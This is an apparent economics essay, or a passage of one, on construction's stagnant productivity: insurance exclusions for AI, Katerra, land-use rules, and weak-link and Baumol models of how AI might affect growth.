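Insurers paid more attention to AI during 2026 but did not change the price of cover for designers much. *Most A&E liability insurers plan rate hikes in 2026* (Araullo, 2026) reports a survey of 15 large insurers by the broker Ames & Gough. Twelve saw design firms' use of AI as a potential disruptor, and eleven planned modest rate rises, citing claim costs and economic uncertainty as well as AI. *Architects & engineers professional liability (A&E)*, by the broker Lockton, describes stable terms and flat or slightly higher rates, with underwriters now examining how firms control their use of AI. Most underwriters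 in NSPE's survey had not yet made AI part of their criteria.

Insurance exclusions could matter more than prices. General liability insurance covers injury and property damage caused by a business, and is separate from a designer's professional policy. *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026) reports that standard forms for excluding generative AI from general liability cover have been available since January 2026. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) counts 2,369 exclusion records in force in August, with no replacement cover from state-licensed insurers. The count doesn't give the share of policies affected. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November exclusions were also spreading through professional policies.

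Many insurance policies do not mention AI, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning that this omission could lead to disputed claims. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, told Saini that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (*Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026).

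An engineer is worst off when their seal makes them liable for an undersized beam and their insurance policy excludes it because AI did the calculation. A small firm in that position might sensibly avoid using AI for structural work, however accurate it is. Foundamental expects the problem to favour companies that use AI internally to sell finished engineering work, and accept responsibility for it, over companies that sell AI tools to engineers. Such a company would still need a licensed engineer and an insurer willing to cover the work.

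## Separating information problems from physical and regulatory limits

Better software or better contracts could reduce the cost of poor data exchange and unclear liability. Other obstacles would remain even if every firm on a project had perfect information for free. Workers would still have to truck ducts to the site and lift them into the ceiling, and neighbours could still block the building. CAD and BIM could never have removed these limits, so their persistence is weak evidence of how well the tools worked.

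### Sites, small runs and bulky parts

Manufacturers cut costs by repeating an operation thousands of times, which lets them improve the method and spread the expense of specialized machines over many units. Potter argues that builders can rarely repeat their work this way. Plots differ in size, shape, slope and the location of pipes and cables. Soil, temperature, wind and earthquake risk vary by region, and around 20,000 American jurisdictions issue permits with different requirements. He finds little evidence that buyers' desire for unique homes is a major obstacle.

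Software can deal with part of this variation. For 100 houses on 100 different slopes, a good design program could produce all the foundation plans for little more than the cost of one, but crews would still have to dig 100 different foundations.

Production runs are also short. Builders complete about a million single-family houses a year in the United States, where people buy 15 million cars and 100 billion aluminium cans. One factory could not supply the whole country, because large building parts are expensive to move. The practical limit for shipping them is about a day's drive, so dozens of factories make mobile homes, each for its own region. Goldman Sachs puts prefabrication at about 5 percent of new homes, down from a third at its peak in the 1960s. If builders completed a million homes a year and 40 factories shared that 5 percent equally, each would make 1,250 homes a year, or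 about five per working day.

Building in a factory adds costs because the manufacturer has to divide the building into pieces that fit on a truck, strengthen them for the journey and add connectors to join them on site. Erlich (2023), in *Why Modular Building Hasn't Revolutionized Construction*, also names the cost of producing and transporting modules as a significant barrier.

Materials make up roughly half the cost of building a house, so a house that costs $300,000 to build would still cost about $150,000 if site labour became free. Large, efficient factories already produce the timber, plasterboard and concrete, and Potter therefore sees little room to make them cheaper. Their low prices also keep out substitutes. Many builders want a replacement for plasterboard, which is slow to install, but every alternative so far costs substantially more. Material costs limit how far building prices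 can fall, but they do not explain stagnant output per worker, because value added excludes purchased materials.

Sites also varied and modules were also bulky before 1970, when construction productivity was rising. D'Amico and colleagues find that between 1935 and 1970 homes per construction worker often grew faster than cars per car worker. After 1970 the two industries diverged. General contractors built 0.96 homes per employee in 1939 and 0.98 in 2022, while cars per worker rose from 4.8 to about 25 by 2020.

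One explanation is that builders had a single round of mechanisation and then ran out of easy gains. According to Goldman Sachs, machinery rose from 4 to 12 percent of construction costs between 1948 and 1968, then slipped to 10 percent and stayed there. Builders have had most of today's major machines, such as bulldozers, concrete mixers and cranes, since the 1950s. On this account, physical limits mattered more once crews had finished replacing shovels with diggers.

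### What Katerra tested

Katerra, a Californian start-up, tried to get rid of both the handovers between firms and much of the site work. Michael Marks, who had run the electronics manufacturer Flextronics, co-founded it in 2015 to supply building materials directly from factories. Architect Magazine's *Katerra's $2 Billion Legacy* reports that architects would not specify its products, so in 2016 the company began designing its own buildings. It hired people from Autodesk to write its own design software, and opened factories. One in Phoenix made whole walls with the windows, insulation, wiring and plumbing already in place, according to Construction Dive. Katerra was also the general contractor.

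In principle, a single company, Katerra, controlled the model, the factory and the site. It grew to 7,500 employees, spent more than $2 billion in six years and filed for bankruptcy in June 2021. Its timber factory in Spokane sold for $50 million.

Some of its trouble came from limits that software does not affect. Buildings were mostly one-offs, so orders never became steady enough to fill the factories. Ken Lowney, an architect who works on prefabricated housing, told Construction Dive that modular firms regularly ask clients to choose from a few standard flats and that "no one ever sticks to it". Developers also preferred the engineers and subcontractors they already knew.

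Katerra is still a poor test of industrialised construction, because so much else went wrong. It bought architecture and construction firms that kept their own methods, which left it internally fragmented. Managers spent heavily on internet-connected devices that did not make building more efficient. By 2019 the company had failed to complete about a dozen projects and could name only one that it had delivered on time. Michael Green, an architect who sold it a stake in his firm, defends the idea and says it was badly executed. Jones and Glass, in *Why Katerra’s demise shouldn’t deter construction’s innovators*, agree that the failure does not show that construction can never industrialise. Former partners have a reason to take this view, but The Builder's Daily cites working examples of similar principles, including Sekisui House in Japan and Clayton Homes in the United States.

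Software and factories together were not enough, at least for Katerra. For a forecast, it is more useful to know how much factory building saves when it goes well. Pro Builder's summary of a McKinsey report gives a potential saving of up to 20 percent, or a loss of up to 10 percent if delivery or material costs jump. If every builder saved the full 20 percent, the same inputs would yield 25 percent more building. Over thirty years that is about 0.75 percent a year, more than twice the highest estimate for CAD and BIM but well short of the economy's 2 percent.

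### Land-use rules and the size of builders

Factory-based builders also need planning approval. The Productivity Institute, a British research body, describes approval as consistently the most unpredictable and time-consuming part of building, whatever the method.

D'Amico and colleagues argue that local control over land use explains part of the reversal around 1970. Large projects are harder to get approved, so developers propose smaller ones. The same number of houses is harder to supervise when spread across many small sites, so small projects keep firms small. A small firm has little reason to invest in a new method that it would use on only a few houses.

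In their model, the chance that a project of *b* homes wins approval is (*b*₀/*b*)^ρ, where *b*₀ is a size small enough to be sure of approval and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how strict the rules are. With *b*₀ at 10 homes and ρ at 0.5, a 40-home project has a 50 percent chance and a 1,000-home project has a 10 percent chance. Making the project 25 times larger therefore raises the expected number of approved homes only fivefold, from 20 to 100. Rules that make it expensive to enter an industry instead make firms larger, because fewer firms share the market. This may be why manufacturing could become more productive while regulation grew.

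Builders are small. Two-fifths of workers in single-family house building are in firms with fewer than five employees, against 2 percent in manufacturing. Very large projects have also become rarer. In 1947 the builder Levitt & Sons bought 1,400 acres of farmland on Long Island and eventually built more than 17,000 houses there. It split the work into 26 steps and moved a team for each step from house to house. Among some 3,600 plots that developers bought for single-family housing between 2013 and 2018, the median was seven acres and the largest 1,049. D'Amico and colleagues estimate from property records that the largest 1 percent of projects supplied 37 percent of new houses in 1950–51 and 24 percent in 2018–19. The median project remained a single house.

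Firms with more than 500 employees build over four times as many homes per worker as the smallest firms. D'Amico and colleagues calculate what would happen if house builders had the same mix of firm sizes as manufacturers:

| Share of the size–productivity link that is causal | Gain in homes per worker | Gain in revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|
| All | 119% | 90% |
| Half | 59.5% | 45% |
| One-tenth | 11.9% | 9% |

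The often-quoted gain of 60 percent is in the middle row, and it assumes the "half" figure. Efficient builders win more work and grow, so some of the link between size and productivity must come from productivity's effect on size. An Australian report quoted by Aussienomics put the gain from matching manufacturing's firm sizes at only 12 percent of revenue.

The table also doesn't measure the effect of regulation, since firms may be small for other reasons. To estimate that effect, D'Amico and colleagues compared American metropolitan areas using an index of land-use strictness. An increase of one standard deviation, roughly the gap between Atlanta and San Francisco, is associated with 5.4 percent less revenue per construction employee. A loss of that size, spread over fifty years, would lower annual growth by about 0.1 percentage points.

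Elsie Peng, an economist at Goldman Sachs, gets a much larger figure from country-level measures of regulation. She estimates that tighter American rules have cut construction productivity growth by 0.7 percentage points a year since the 1960s, and that approval delays did the most harm. Over fifty years that compounds to a productivity loss of about 30 percent. If regulation affected productivity only as much as comparisons between cities suggest, the rules would have had to tighten by more than six times the gap between Atlanta and San Francisco to cause that loss.

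Both estimates could be right if strict rules discourage invention across the country. Builders in Atlanta would lack the new methods too, so comparing cities would not show the loss. Construction's share of American patents did fall from 8.5 percent in 1909 to 2.5 percent in 2020. Over the past fifty years, listed construction companies spent 0.04 percent of revenue on research and development, against 3.58 percent in manufacturing. But a firm that can seldom put up the same building twice would spend little on research under any zoning code, so these figures also fit the physical explanation.

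Potter, whose objections appear in Yield PRO's *Is land-use regulation holding back construction productivity?*, thinks the argument that it does is broadly right in direction. But he distrusts homes per worker as a measure because houses have grown larger and builders do more renovation. D'Amico and colleagues accept that correcting for both could eliminate the decline, though it would not produce growth like that of other industries. Potter also points out that building costs were outpacing inflation long before modern land-use rules, and that giant builders such as D.R. Horton exist, though they run each local market almost as a separate business.

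His most damaging objection is that Levitt was not necessarily more efficient than firms building a few hundred houses a year, even in the 1950s. If so, scale raises builders' productivity much less than the fourfold gap in homes per worker suggests, and loosening the rules would also raise it less.

The pattern across types of building also fits the theory poorly. Neighbours often fight blocks of flats, yet apartment construction has done much better than road building in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures. This is only a partial test, because road projects also face opposition and environmental reviews. The available estimates fall between 0.1 and 0.7 points a year, and the objections make the lower half of that range more likely.

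Building codes also slow change. Many specify how to build instead of setting a target to meet. Committees typically revise the model codes every three or five years, and some states still use the 2012 version of the International Building Code. Rules for tall heavy-timber buildings took more than a decade to enter the model code. An engineer who uses software to design a cheaper wall may therefore wait years for permission to build it.

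### Work that stays where it is

An industry can become more productive without any firm improving, if work moves to the more productive firms. For example, two states might each employ half of all builders, one producing $120,000 per worker and the other $80,000, for an average of $100,000. If the more productive state's share of workers rises to three-quarters, the average becomes $110,000.

Goolsbee and Syverson looked for such shifts in census data from 1972 to 2017. They tested whether states with high output per construction worker later gained a larger share of national building. These states lost share over five-year periods, and there was no clear relationship over the full 45 years.

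The five-year result may be partly an artefact of local booms. During a boom, a state has unusually high output per worker and an unusually large share of national building. When the boom ends, its share falls, which looks like work leaving a productive place. The 45-year comparison should suffer less from this, but it still reveals little about individual firms. Buildings stay where people need them, so an efficient Texan contractor can't export an office building to New York. It could open a branch there, but state totals wouldn't show that. The evidence does show that construction has not had the easy gains that come when customers switch to a better factory elsewhere.

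Builders also gained little from inventions in other industries. Peng notes that the main breakthroughs of the past fifty years came in fields far from construction's supply chain, such as information technology, communications and chemicals. She estimates that technology has added 0.8 percentage points to construction's annual productivity growth since 1965, compared with 1 to 1.3 points in other industries.

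That shortfall of 0.2 to 0.5 points is a small part of the 2.2-point gap between construction and the wider economy. Peng attributes another 0.7 points to regulation and about 0.7 points a year to measurement errors, but the measurement figure covers only 1990 to 2024, so the estimates do not add up exactly. On her figures, construction would still have lagged well behind the economy even if it had absorbed new technology as well as other industries did.

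### Which causes better tools could remove

Some causes are partly information problems. Software could speed up the part of permitting that checks plans against the code, but officials or neighbours can still decide the outcome on other grounds. A zoning board could refuse a 400-home project even if an AI system had prepared a perfect application.

In the table, software-only AI means AI that works on documents, designs and schedules without controlling machines on site. The robot column assumes affordable machines that can handle irregular sites. Software has its clearest effect on data exchange, but the measured losses from poor data exchange are small.

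| Cause | Strength of the evidence | Did CAD or BIM touch it? | Could software-only AI? | Could robots? | Could legal change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data lost between firms | Strong, but the cost is small | Partly | Yes, much of it | No | Partly, if officials accept models |
| Unclear liability for shared models | Moderate; nobody has measured the cost | No | Partly, by working from ordinary drawings | No | Yes |
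| Sites that differ | Strong, but does not explain the 1970 downturn alone | In design only | In design only | Yes | Partly, through more uniform codes |
| Short runs and bulky parts | Strong, with the same limit | Little | Little | Partly, by automating work on site | Partly, through a wider market for each design |
| Costly share of already cheap materials | Strong for prices, weak for output per worker | Little | Little | Little | Little |
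| Land-use rules | Moderate; 0.1 to 0.7 points a year | No | Little | No | Yes |
| Building codes and permits | Moderate; good examples but no total | Little | Partly, through faster checking | No | Yes |
| Work not moving to productive states | Weak to moderate | No | Little | Little | Perhaps |
| Little innovation or spillover | Moderate; 0.2 to 0.5 points a year | Partly | Partly, through cheaper research and design | Yes | Partly, through codes that admit new methods |

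## Calculating how a lagging sector limits total growth

Construction's productivity stayed roughly flat for decades while the whole economy's grew by about 2 percent a year. How much this slows total growth depends on how large construction is and how easily people can replace buildings with other things.

### The direct drag

Goolsbee and Syverson calculate how much faster the economy would have grown if construction productivity had risen by 1 percent a year after 1970 instead of falling by about 1 percent. They multiply the two-point difference by 0.09, the ratio of the industry's sales to GDP. Productivity in the whole economy would have grown 0.18 percentage points a year faster, which compounds to about 10 percent more output per worker over fifty years. The corrected estimate of construction's productivity growth is near zero, two points below the economy's, so the same calculation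 gives the amount by which the industry's failure to keep up reduced growth.

Economists call the ratio of an industry's sales to GDP its Domar weight. It uses sales instead of value added because an industry can also save on what it buys. Builders sell about $9 of work for every $100 of GDP. If they put up the same buildings with 1 percent less of everything, including timber and concrete, they would free 9 cents' worth of resources for other uses, or 0.09 percent of GDP.

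But Goolsbee and Syverson measure productivity as value added per worker, which leaves out materials. Only about $4.30 of the $9 is the builders' own value added, so if each worker added 1 percent more value, the economy would gain 4.3 cents. Cobbold (2003), in *A Comparison of Gross Output and Value-Added Methods of Productivity Estimation*, explains that productivity measured on value added needs value-added shares as weights. TFP growth measured on value added is also higher than TFP growth measured on sales, by the ratio of sales to value added, which is about 2.1 in construction. Multiplying a value-added figure by a sales weight therefore roughly doubles the estimated effect. With a weight of 0.043, the drag is just under 0.09 points a year, and the loss after fifty years is about 4 percent.

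Either weight gives only a first approximation, because the calculation treats the make-up of the economy as fixed. Spending can shift towards slow-growing sectors as their prices rise, which gives their slow growth more weight. Baqaee and Farhi (2019) estimate in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* that this shift reduced American TFP growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points in total, or about 0.3 points a year. That estimate covers all slow-growing sectors, not just construction.

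The calculation also ignores other industries' use of buildings as capital. If warehouses become expensive, a retailer builds fewer of them and its staff have less to work with. *Aggregate Implications of Changing Sectoral Trends* (2019) finds that such links can raise a sector's effect on long-run growth to more than three times its share of value added. If construction's effect were three times its share, the drag on growth would be 3 × 0.043 × 2, or about 0.26 percentage points a year.

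Marginal Revolution's *Something is wrong with construction* (2019) quotes a much larger figure from a draft of the same research, which attributes 30 percent of a 2.3-point fall in trend GDP growth since the war to construction, or 0.7 points a year. A summary for the San Francisco Fed, *How Have Changing Sectoral Trends Affected GDP Growth?* (2019), attributes 60 percent of the fall to construction, nondurable goods, and professional and business services together. These figures include slower growth in the number of workers as well as in productivity, and they start from a period when construction was doing unusually well. They measure how much growth slowed after the boom. A forecaster needs to know how much a stagnant sector subtracts from growth, and a reasonable range for that is 0.1 to 0.3 points a year, out of total growth of about 2 percent.

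### When a task becomes free

Sales weights work for small changes. They are a poor guide to what happens when a tool makes a whole category of work almost free, as some forecasters expect AI to do. For that, economists describe production as a set of tasks that complement one another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, write total output *Y* as

*Y*^((σ−1)/σ) = the sum, over all tasks, of α × (amount of the task)^((σ−1)/σ)

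where α is the importance of each task and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can replace another. At σ = 0, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like a bicycle's frame and wheels. At σ = 0.5, a 10 percent fall in the relative price of a task leads firms to use only about 5 percent more of it. Above 1, production could manage without any particular task. At exactly 1, it needs at least a little of every task, but enough of one can make up for a shortage of another. Below 1, that is no longer possible, and every task is a weak link, one that production cannot do without, so that slow progress in it limits total output.

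When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task's term in the sum shrinks as firms do more of it. If the task becomes free and firms do unlimited amounts of it, its term falls to zero. In a competitive economy, each term's share of the sum equals the task's share of costs. Making a task with cost share *s* free therefore shrinks the sum to (1−*s*) of its old value, and undoing the exponent gives the effect on output:

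output multiplier with other inputs fixed = (1−*s*)^(σ/(σ−1))

In this version, the people who used to do the task contribute nothing afterwards. If they and their equipment move to the other tasks, each of those gets 1/(1−*s*) times as many inputs, and the multiplier becomes

output multiplier with freed inputs moved = (1−*s*)^(1/(σ−1))

The table uses a cost share of 8 percent, about what design costs on a building project.

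| σ | Output multiplier, other inputs fixed | Output multiplier, freed inputs moved to other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.03 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 1.18 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

At σ = 0.25, free design would let the industry build 12 percent more with the same people and machines. At σ = 0.9, it would more than double output, which is hard to believe because drawings can't replace bricks. Within a single project, σ is probably low. The earlier example, in which free information work worth 10 percent of a building's cost yielded 11 percent more building, assumes that σ = 0 and that the freed inputs move to the rest of the work.

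CAD and BIM never made design free, though, so we need the result for a smaller improvement. If a task becomes *a* times as productive and firms move inputs to wherever they are most useful, output rises by a factor of ((1−*s*) + *s* × *a*^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1)). For the same 8 percent share, the gains in output are:

| Design becomes | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as productive | 4.5% | 4.9% | 5.5% |
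| 10 times as productive | 9.5% | 11.9% | 18% |
| 1,000 times as productive | 11.7% | 17.5% | 50% |
| Free | 11.8% | 18.1% | 130% |

The elasticity barely matters when a tool only doubles productivity in a task, but it becomes decisive once the task is tens or thousands of times cheaper. CAD and BIM belong in the top row at best, so we could not learn how construction would respond to free design even from perfect records of what they saved. The same is true of other modest technologies that forecasters use as precedents for AI.

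### How large is σ?

Nobody has directly measured σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, so economists infer it from the elasticity between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies with a mean estimate of 0.3, and newer work with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They argue that these numbers are upper bounds for σ. When machines become cheaper, firms use more machinery in tasks they have already automated and also automate tasks that people used to do. The second response makes capital and labour look easier to substitute than tasks are. Jones and Tonetti therefore use 0.3.

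Others choose higher values. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that models of AI-driven growth usually set σ between 0.5 and 0.67. The paper uses 0.61, taken from an Epoch AI model, and tests values from 0 to 0.83. Some estimates for AI research imply that computing power cannot replace researchers at all, while others imply that it can do so easily.

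Computers provide some independent evidence that σ is below 1. If tasks were easy to substitute, businesses would have spent a growing share of their money on computing as computer prices fell. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of income in American business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 percent, while the amount of computing power grew enormously. As the 1990s rise suggests, the share also depends on how many tasks people hand to computers, so the later fall could partly reflect a lack of new uses.

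British infrastructure contractors are spending more on design even though its price has reportedly fallen. This is weak evidence for an elasticity of substitution (σ) above 1, because some of the increase comes from outsourcing.

Whether σ is 0.3 or 0.61 matters a great deal when the free tasks make up a large part of the economy. Jones and Tonetti consider AI that makes all cognitive work free and assume this work accounts for a third of GDP. At σ = 0.3, with other inputs fixed, GDP rises by only 18 or 19 percent. At σ = 0.61, the same formula gives 89 percent.

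Growth can depend even more on whether displaced workers move to other tasks. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a calculation from the published version of Jones's essay on AI. If AI replaces all cognitive labour, taken to be half of all inputs, GDP rises by 19 percent. The fixed-input formula gives that figure at σ = 0.2. If everyone whose work AI took over moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, GDP would rise by 138 percent at the same σ. Workers need time to retrain, so the smaller figure is closer to the short run and the larger one to the long run.

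### What unlimited software would add

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, applies the same reasoning to software. According to Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, software is 2 percent of GDP, so with infinite software we would be "just 2% richer". With Tonetti, Jones gives a range of gains:

| σ | Gain from unlimited software, other inputs fixed | Gain with freed inputs moved |
|---|---|---|
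| 0.25 | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 4.1% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 8.4% |

The often-repeated 2 percent gain assumes σ = 0.5. At the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain is under 1 percent, or 2.9 percent if programmers find other work. These are all one-time gains, so a 2 percent gain spread over a decade adds 0.2 percentage points to annual growth for ten years and nothing afterward.

The calculation correctly answers a narrow question. We already have a lot of software, and firms with every program they could want would still need trucks or nurses. But the calculation greatly underestimates the effect of cheap software, because it holds constant most of the things that cheap software would change.

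Measuring software's share is the smallest of these problems. Jones and Tonetti use the GDP share of the publishing industries, a category that includes software, which was under 1.7 percent in 2021. That leaves out programs that banks and carmakers write for their own use. Doubling the share would roughly double the gain.

New uses matter more, because the 2 percent covers only tasks that software already does. If programs cost nothing, firms would write them for jobs that people now do by hand, such as chasing late invoices or checking delivery notes, and *s* would grow. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but never given them new tasks, at least 87 percent of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. The estimate depends on the share of tasks that machines had taken over in each decade, which Jones and Tonetti obtained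 from OpenAI's Deep Research tool. It drops to 57 percent if σ is 0.1.

Work that does not yet exist is harder to include. Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks and treat an invention as a new way of doing an existing task, as when a tractor replaces an ox at ploughing. They point out that adding tasks could lower output in a model where every task is essential. To represent the invention of entirely new products, they would need a different model, in which variety itself is valuable. They tried adding this to their model and report that it gave many of the same predictions but made the model considerably more complicated.

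Faster research is probably the largest omission. TFP in American private business grew by 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023. If unlimited software sped up research enough to raise that rate by a tenth, to 1.32 percent, the gain in output would pass 2 percent after seventeen years and keep growing for as long as the faster pace lasted.

Jones notes that weak links slow research too, because someone still has to decide which hypothesis to test. How much they slow it depends on how quickly they disappear. Tadepalli models AI research using the weak-link formula, with freed inputs moved to the remaining tasks, and calculates the most research that a fixed number of people could support if AI labour were unlimited. On Tadepalli's central estimates, each doubling of cumulative research effort divides the share of tasks that only humans can do by about 2.5, which raises that ceiling elevenfold.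 Actual research rises much less, because AI labour is limited. Progress in AI research keeps itself accelerating in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, but that share depends on the chosen parameter ranges and is not a probability.

Growth models also disagree about how much weak links limit growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's finding that weak links slow growth with a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. When Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation continues to spread, growth does accelerate, but slowly.

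Two critics accept most of the formula but dispute what Jones and Tonetti put into it. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in their model improve all tasks, whereas in practice firms would aim their research at whatever is holding them back. Coey also suggests adding "digital labor", a stock of AI workers that can grow much faster than the human workforce. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, and expects general-purpose robots to bring this about around 2030.

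The formula partly supports this, because the gain grows without limit as *s* approaches 1 for any σ between 0 and 1. But if 5 percent of tasks cannot be automated, making the other 95 percent free multiplies output by only 3.6 at σ = 0.3, with other inputs fixed. Land and energy will also remain scarce, even with robots.

### The Baumol effect

The weak-link formula compares an economy before and after a change, while the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol, describes the transition. Activities whose productivity grows slowly become relatively more expensive and often take a rising share of spending, so the economy's growth rate falls towards theirs. Aghion, Jones and Jones, who applied the idea to AI, conclude that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

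Coey (2025) illustrates the effect with an economy that makes only houses and computer code. Productivity in housing never changes, while productivity in code keeps growing, and people want exactly one unit of code for every house. If there are 100 workers who can each initially make one unit of either, 50 build houses and 50 write code. When coders become twice as productive, about 33 workers write code and 67 build houses. When coders are ten times as productive, about 91 people build houses. Output can approach but never exceed 100 houses and 100 units of code, because nearly everyone is by then a builder and each builder still makes only one house.

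Total growth in this economy is code's share of spending times its productivity growth, plus housing's share times zero. This is the same kind of weighted sum as the direct-drag calculation, except that the weights change over time. If code productivity grows by 10 percent a year, total growth starts at 5 percent. After thirty years, code accounts for less than 5 percent of spending and total growth has fallen to about 0.5 percent, even though code productivity is still growing by 10 percent a year.

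People who can substitute between the two goods will buy more code and less housing when code is cheap. The table repeats the example for different values of σ, which here measures how readily people substitute one good for another in their spending.

| σ between houses and code | Growth at the start | After 10 years | After 30 years | Eventual gain in living standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one unit of code per house) | 5% | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2 times |
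| 0.5 | 5% | 3.8% | 1.8% | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 5% | 4.8% | 4.3% | about 1,000 times |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | no limit |
| 1.5 | 5% | 6.2% | 8.2% | no limit |

For every σ below 1, growth eventually falls to zero, but the cumulative gain by then ranges from twofold to a thousandfold. When σ is above 1, spending shifts towards code, and total growth rises towards 10 percent. A forecaster who knows only that one sector is stuck therefore cannot say whether total growth will stall within a generation.

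Coey concludes that an economy can be transformed even while measured growth is slow. Code stops adding to growth because its price has collapsed and it has become a negligible part of spending, while people have as much of it as they could want. Similarly, the cost of artificial lighting fell enormously, and most of the benefit never appeared in GDP. Coey acknowledges that cumulative growth does track living standards if people's spending patterns don't change as they get richer and statisticians measure quality correctly. In the one-to-one case, people end up only twice as well off, however much code they could have.

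The ease of replacing a lagging sector's output can also change over time. Baumol's example of a stagnant activity was the string quartet, which needs as many players and minutes to perform a piece today as when the composer wrote it. But recordings and broadcasts gave listeners a close substitute, and its productivity rose enormously. Video meetings can likewise replace some office space and online shops some physical ones, though software cannot replace shelter. When buildings are expensive, inventors have more reason to look for such substitutes.

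Construction shows only half of the Baumol effect. Between 1970 and 2020 building work became about 2.7 times as expensive relative to prices overall, as Baumol would have predicted, but construction's share of GDP had no long-run trend. Buyers must therefore have cut the amount of construction they bought, relative to other things, roughly in line with the price increase. If σ between buildings and everything else had been 0.5, all else equal, the industry's share would have risen from 4.3 to about 7 percent, and its drag on total growth would have risen too. The steady share does not prove that σ is close to 1, because incomes, population and interest rates also affect how much people build. But whatever the reason, construction's share has not grown, so its direct drag on total growth has not increased.

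## Judging how far construction stands for the rest of the economy

A drag of 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points a year would hardly change a forecast of AI-driven growth. Construction matters more as a precedent, since other industries might also adopt AI without becoming much more productive. But writers cite construction because its record is so poor, which makes it weak evidence of how often poor results occur.

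*What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (Murray, 2017) covers 14 groups of private industries. Construction came last from 1987 to 2015, with labour productivity falling by 0.7 percent a year while the average rose by 1.8 percent. In wholesale trade, output per hour grew by 6.6 percent a year from 1995 to 2004. Generalising from construction to the whole economy would be as misleading as concluding from wholesale trade that computers transform any industry that buys them.

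### Where information technology paid off

Labour productivity in American business grew by 1.55 percent a year between 1987 and 1995, 3.22 percent between 1995 and 2004, and 1.33 percent between 2004 and 2015. A few industries produced most of the growth between 1995 and 2004. The table gives Murray's figures for some of them.

| Industry | Growth per year, 1995–2004 | Growth per year, 2004–2015 | Points added to total growth, 1995–2004 |
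|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale trade | 6.6% | 1.0% | 0.48 |
| Manufacturing | 6.4% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Information | 5.2% | 5.2% | 0.25 |
| Retail trade | 4.5% | 0.7% | 0.39 |
| Private health care and education | 0.0% | 0.3% | −0.06 |
| Construction | −0.8% | −1.2% | −0.06 |
| All private industries | 2.9% | 1.1% | 2.94 |

Manufacturing, wholesale and retail accounted for about two-thirds of the growth. Over those nine years, output per hour rose by roughly 77 percent in wholesale, 75 percent in manufacturing and 48 percent in retail, but fell by about 7 percent in construction.

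Part of the manufacturing gain came from making computers rather than using them. Jorgenson, Ho and colleagues found in *Industry Origins of the American Productivity Resurgence* (2007) that four industries that produce information technology accounted for nearly all of the acceleration in total factor productivity (TFP) between 1995 and 2000, although they made up only 3 percent of value added. The industries that used the technology most intensively, many of them services, slightly reduced TFP growth in those years, but after 2000 they accounted for almost half of its acceleration.

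Retail is a better comparison with construction, because shops bought computers rather than made them. Their productivity rose as the industry reorganised. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*, found that virtually all of retail's productivity growth in the 1990s came from more productive new stores displacing much less productive ones that closed. An article in McKinsey Quarterly reports that productivity growth in general-merchandise stores more than tripled after 1995, as competitors copied Wal-Mart's very large stores, steady low prices and economies of scale. McKinsey Global Institute's *US productivity growth, 1995–2000* attributes most of that improvement, directly or indirectly, to Wal-Mart. But general merchandise accounted for only 16 percent of the acceleration in retail productivity growth. Strong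 demand and a shift towards more expensive goods also helped.

A retailer with a better system can open the same store in hundreds of towns and take customers from the shops already there. Construction work didn't shift in this way, at least between states, and a contractor can't easily reproduce its best project on the next site. But retailers need permission to build too, and restrictive land-use rules were a large part of why European retailers changed more slowly than American ones, even though they could buy the same computers.

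Output per hour in retail and wholesale grew rapidly for a decade, then by 1 percent a year or less after 2004. Both industries kept their gains, but a forecaster who had extended the fast decade would have greatly overestimated later growth.

Construction is also less unusual than its last place suggests. Jorgenson and colleagues could measure TFP growth in 76 industries between 1960 and 2005, and it was negative in 22 of them. Construction made one of the large negative contributions, along with oil and gas extraction, hospitals, insurance and business services. Insurance and business services consist almost entirely of information work, so they don't face construction's physical constraints. Some of these results may come from poor price indexes, which are as hard to compile for legal advice as for buildings. Still, a forecaster who dismissed construction as a single odd case would be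 too optimistic.

### The productivity J-curve

The delay among heavy users of computers fits the theory in *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021). Under this theory, a general-purpose technology, one with uses across most of the economy, raises productivity only after firms redesign their work around it. National accounts count a new machine as investment but leave out most of the redesign.

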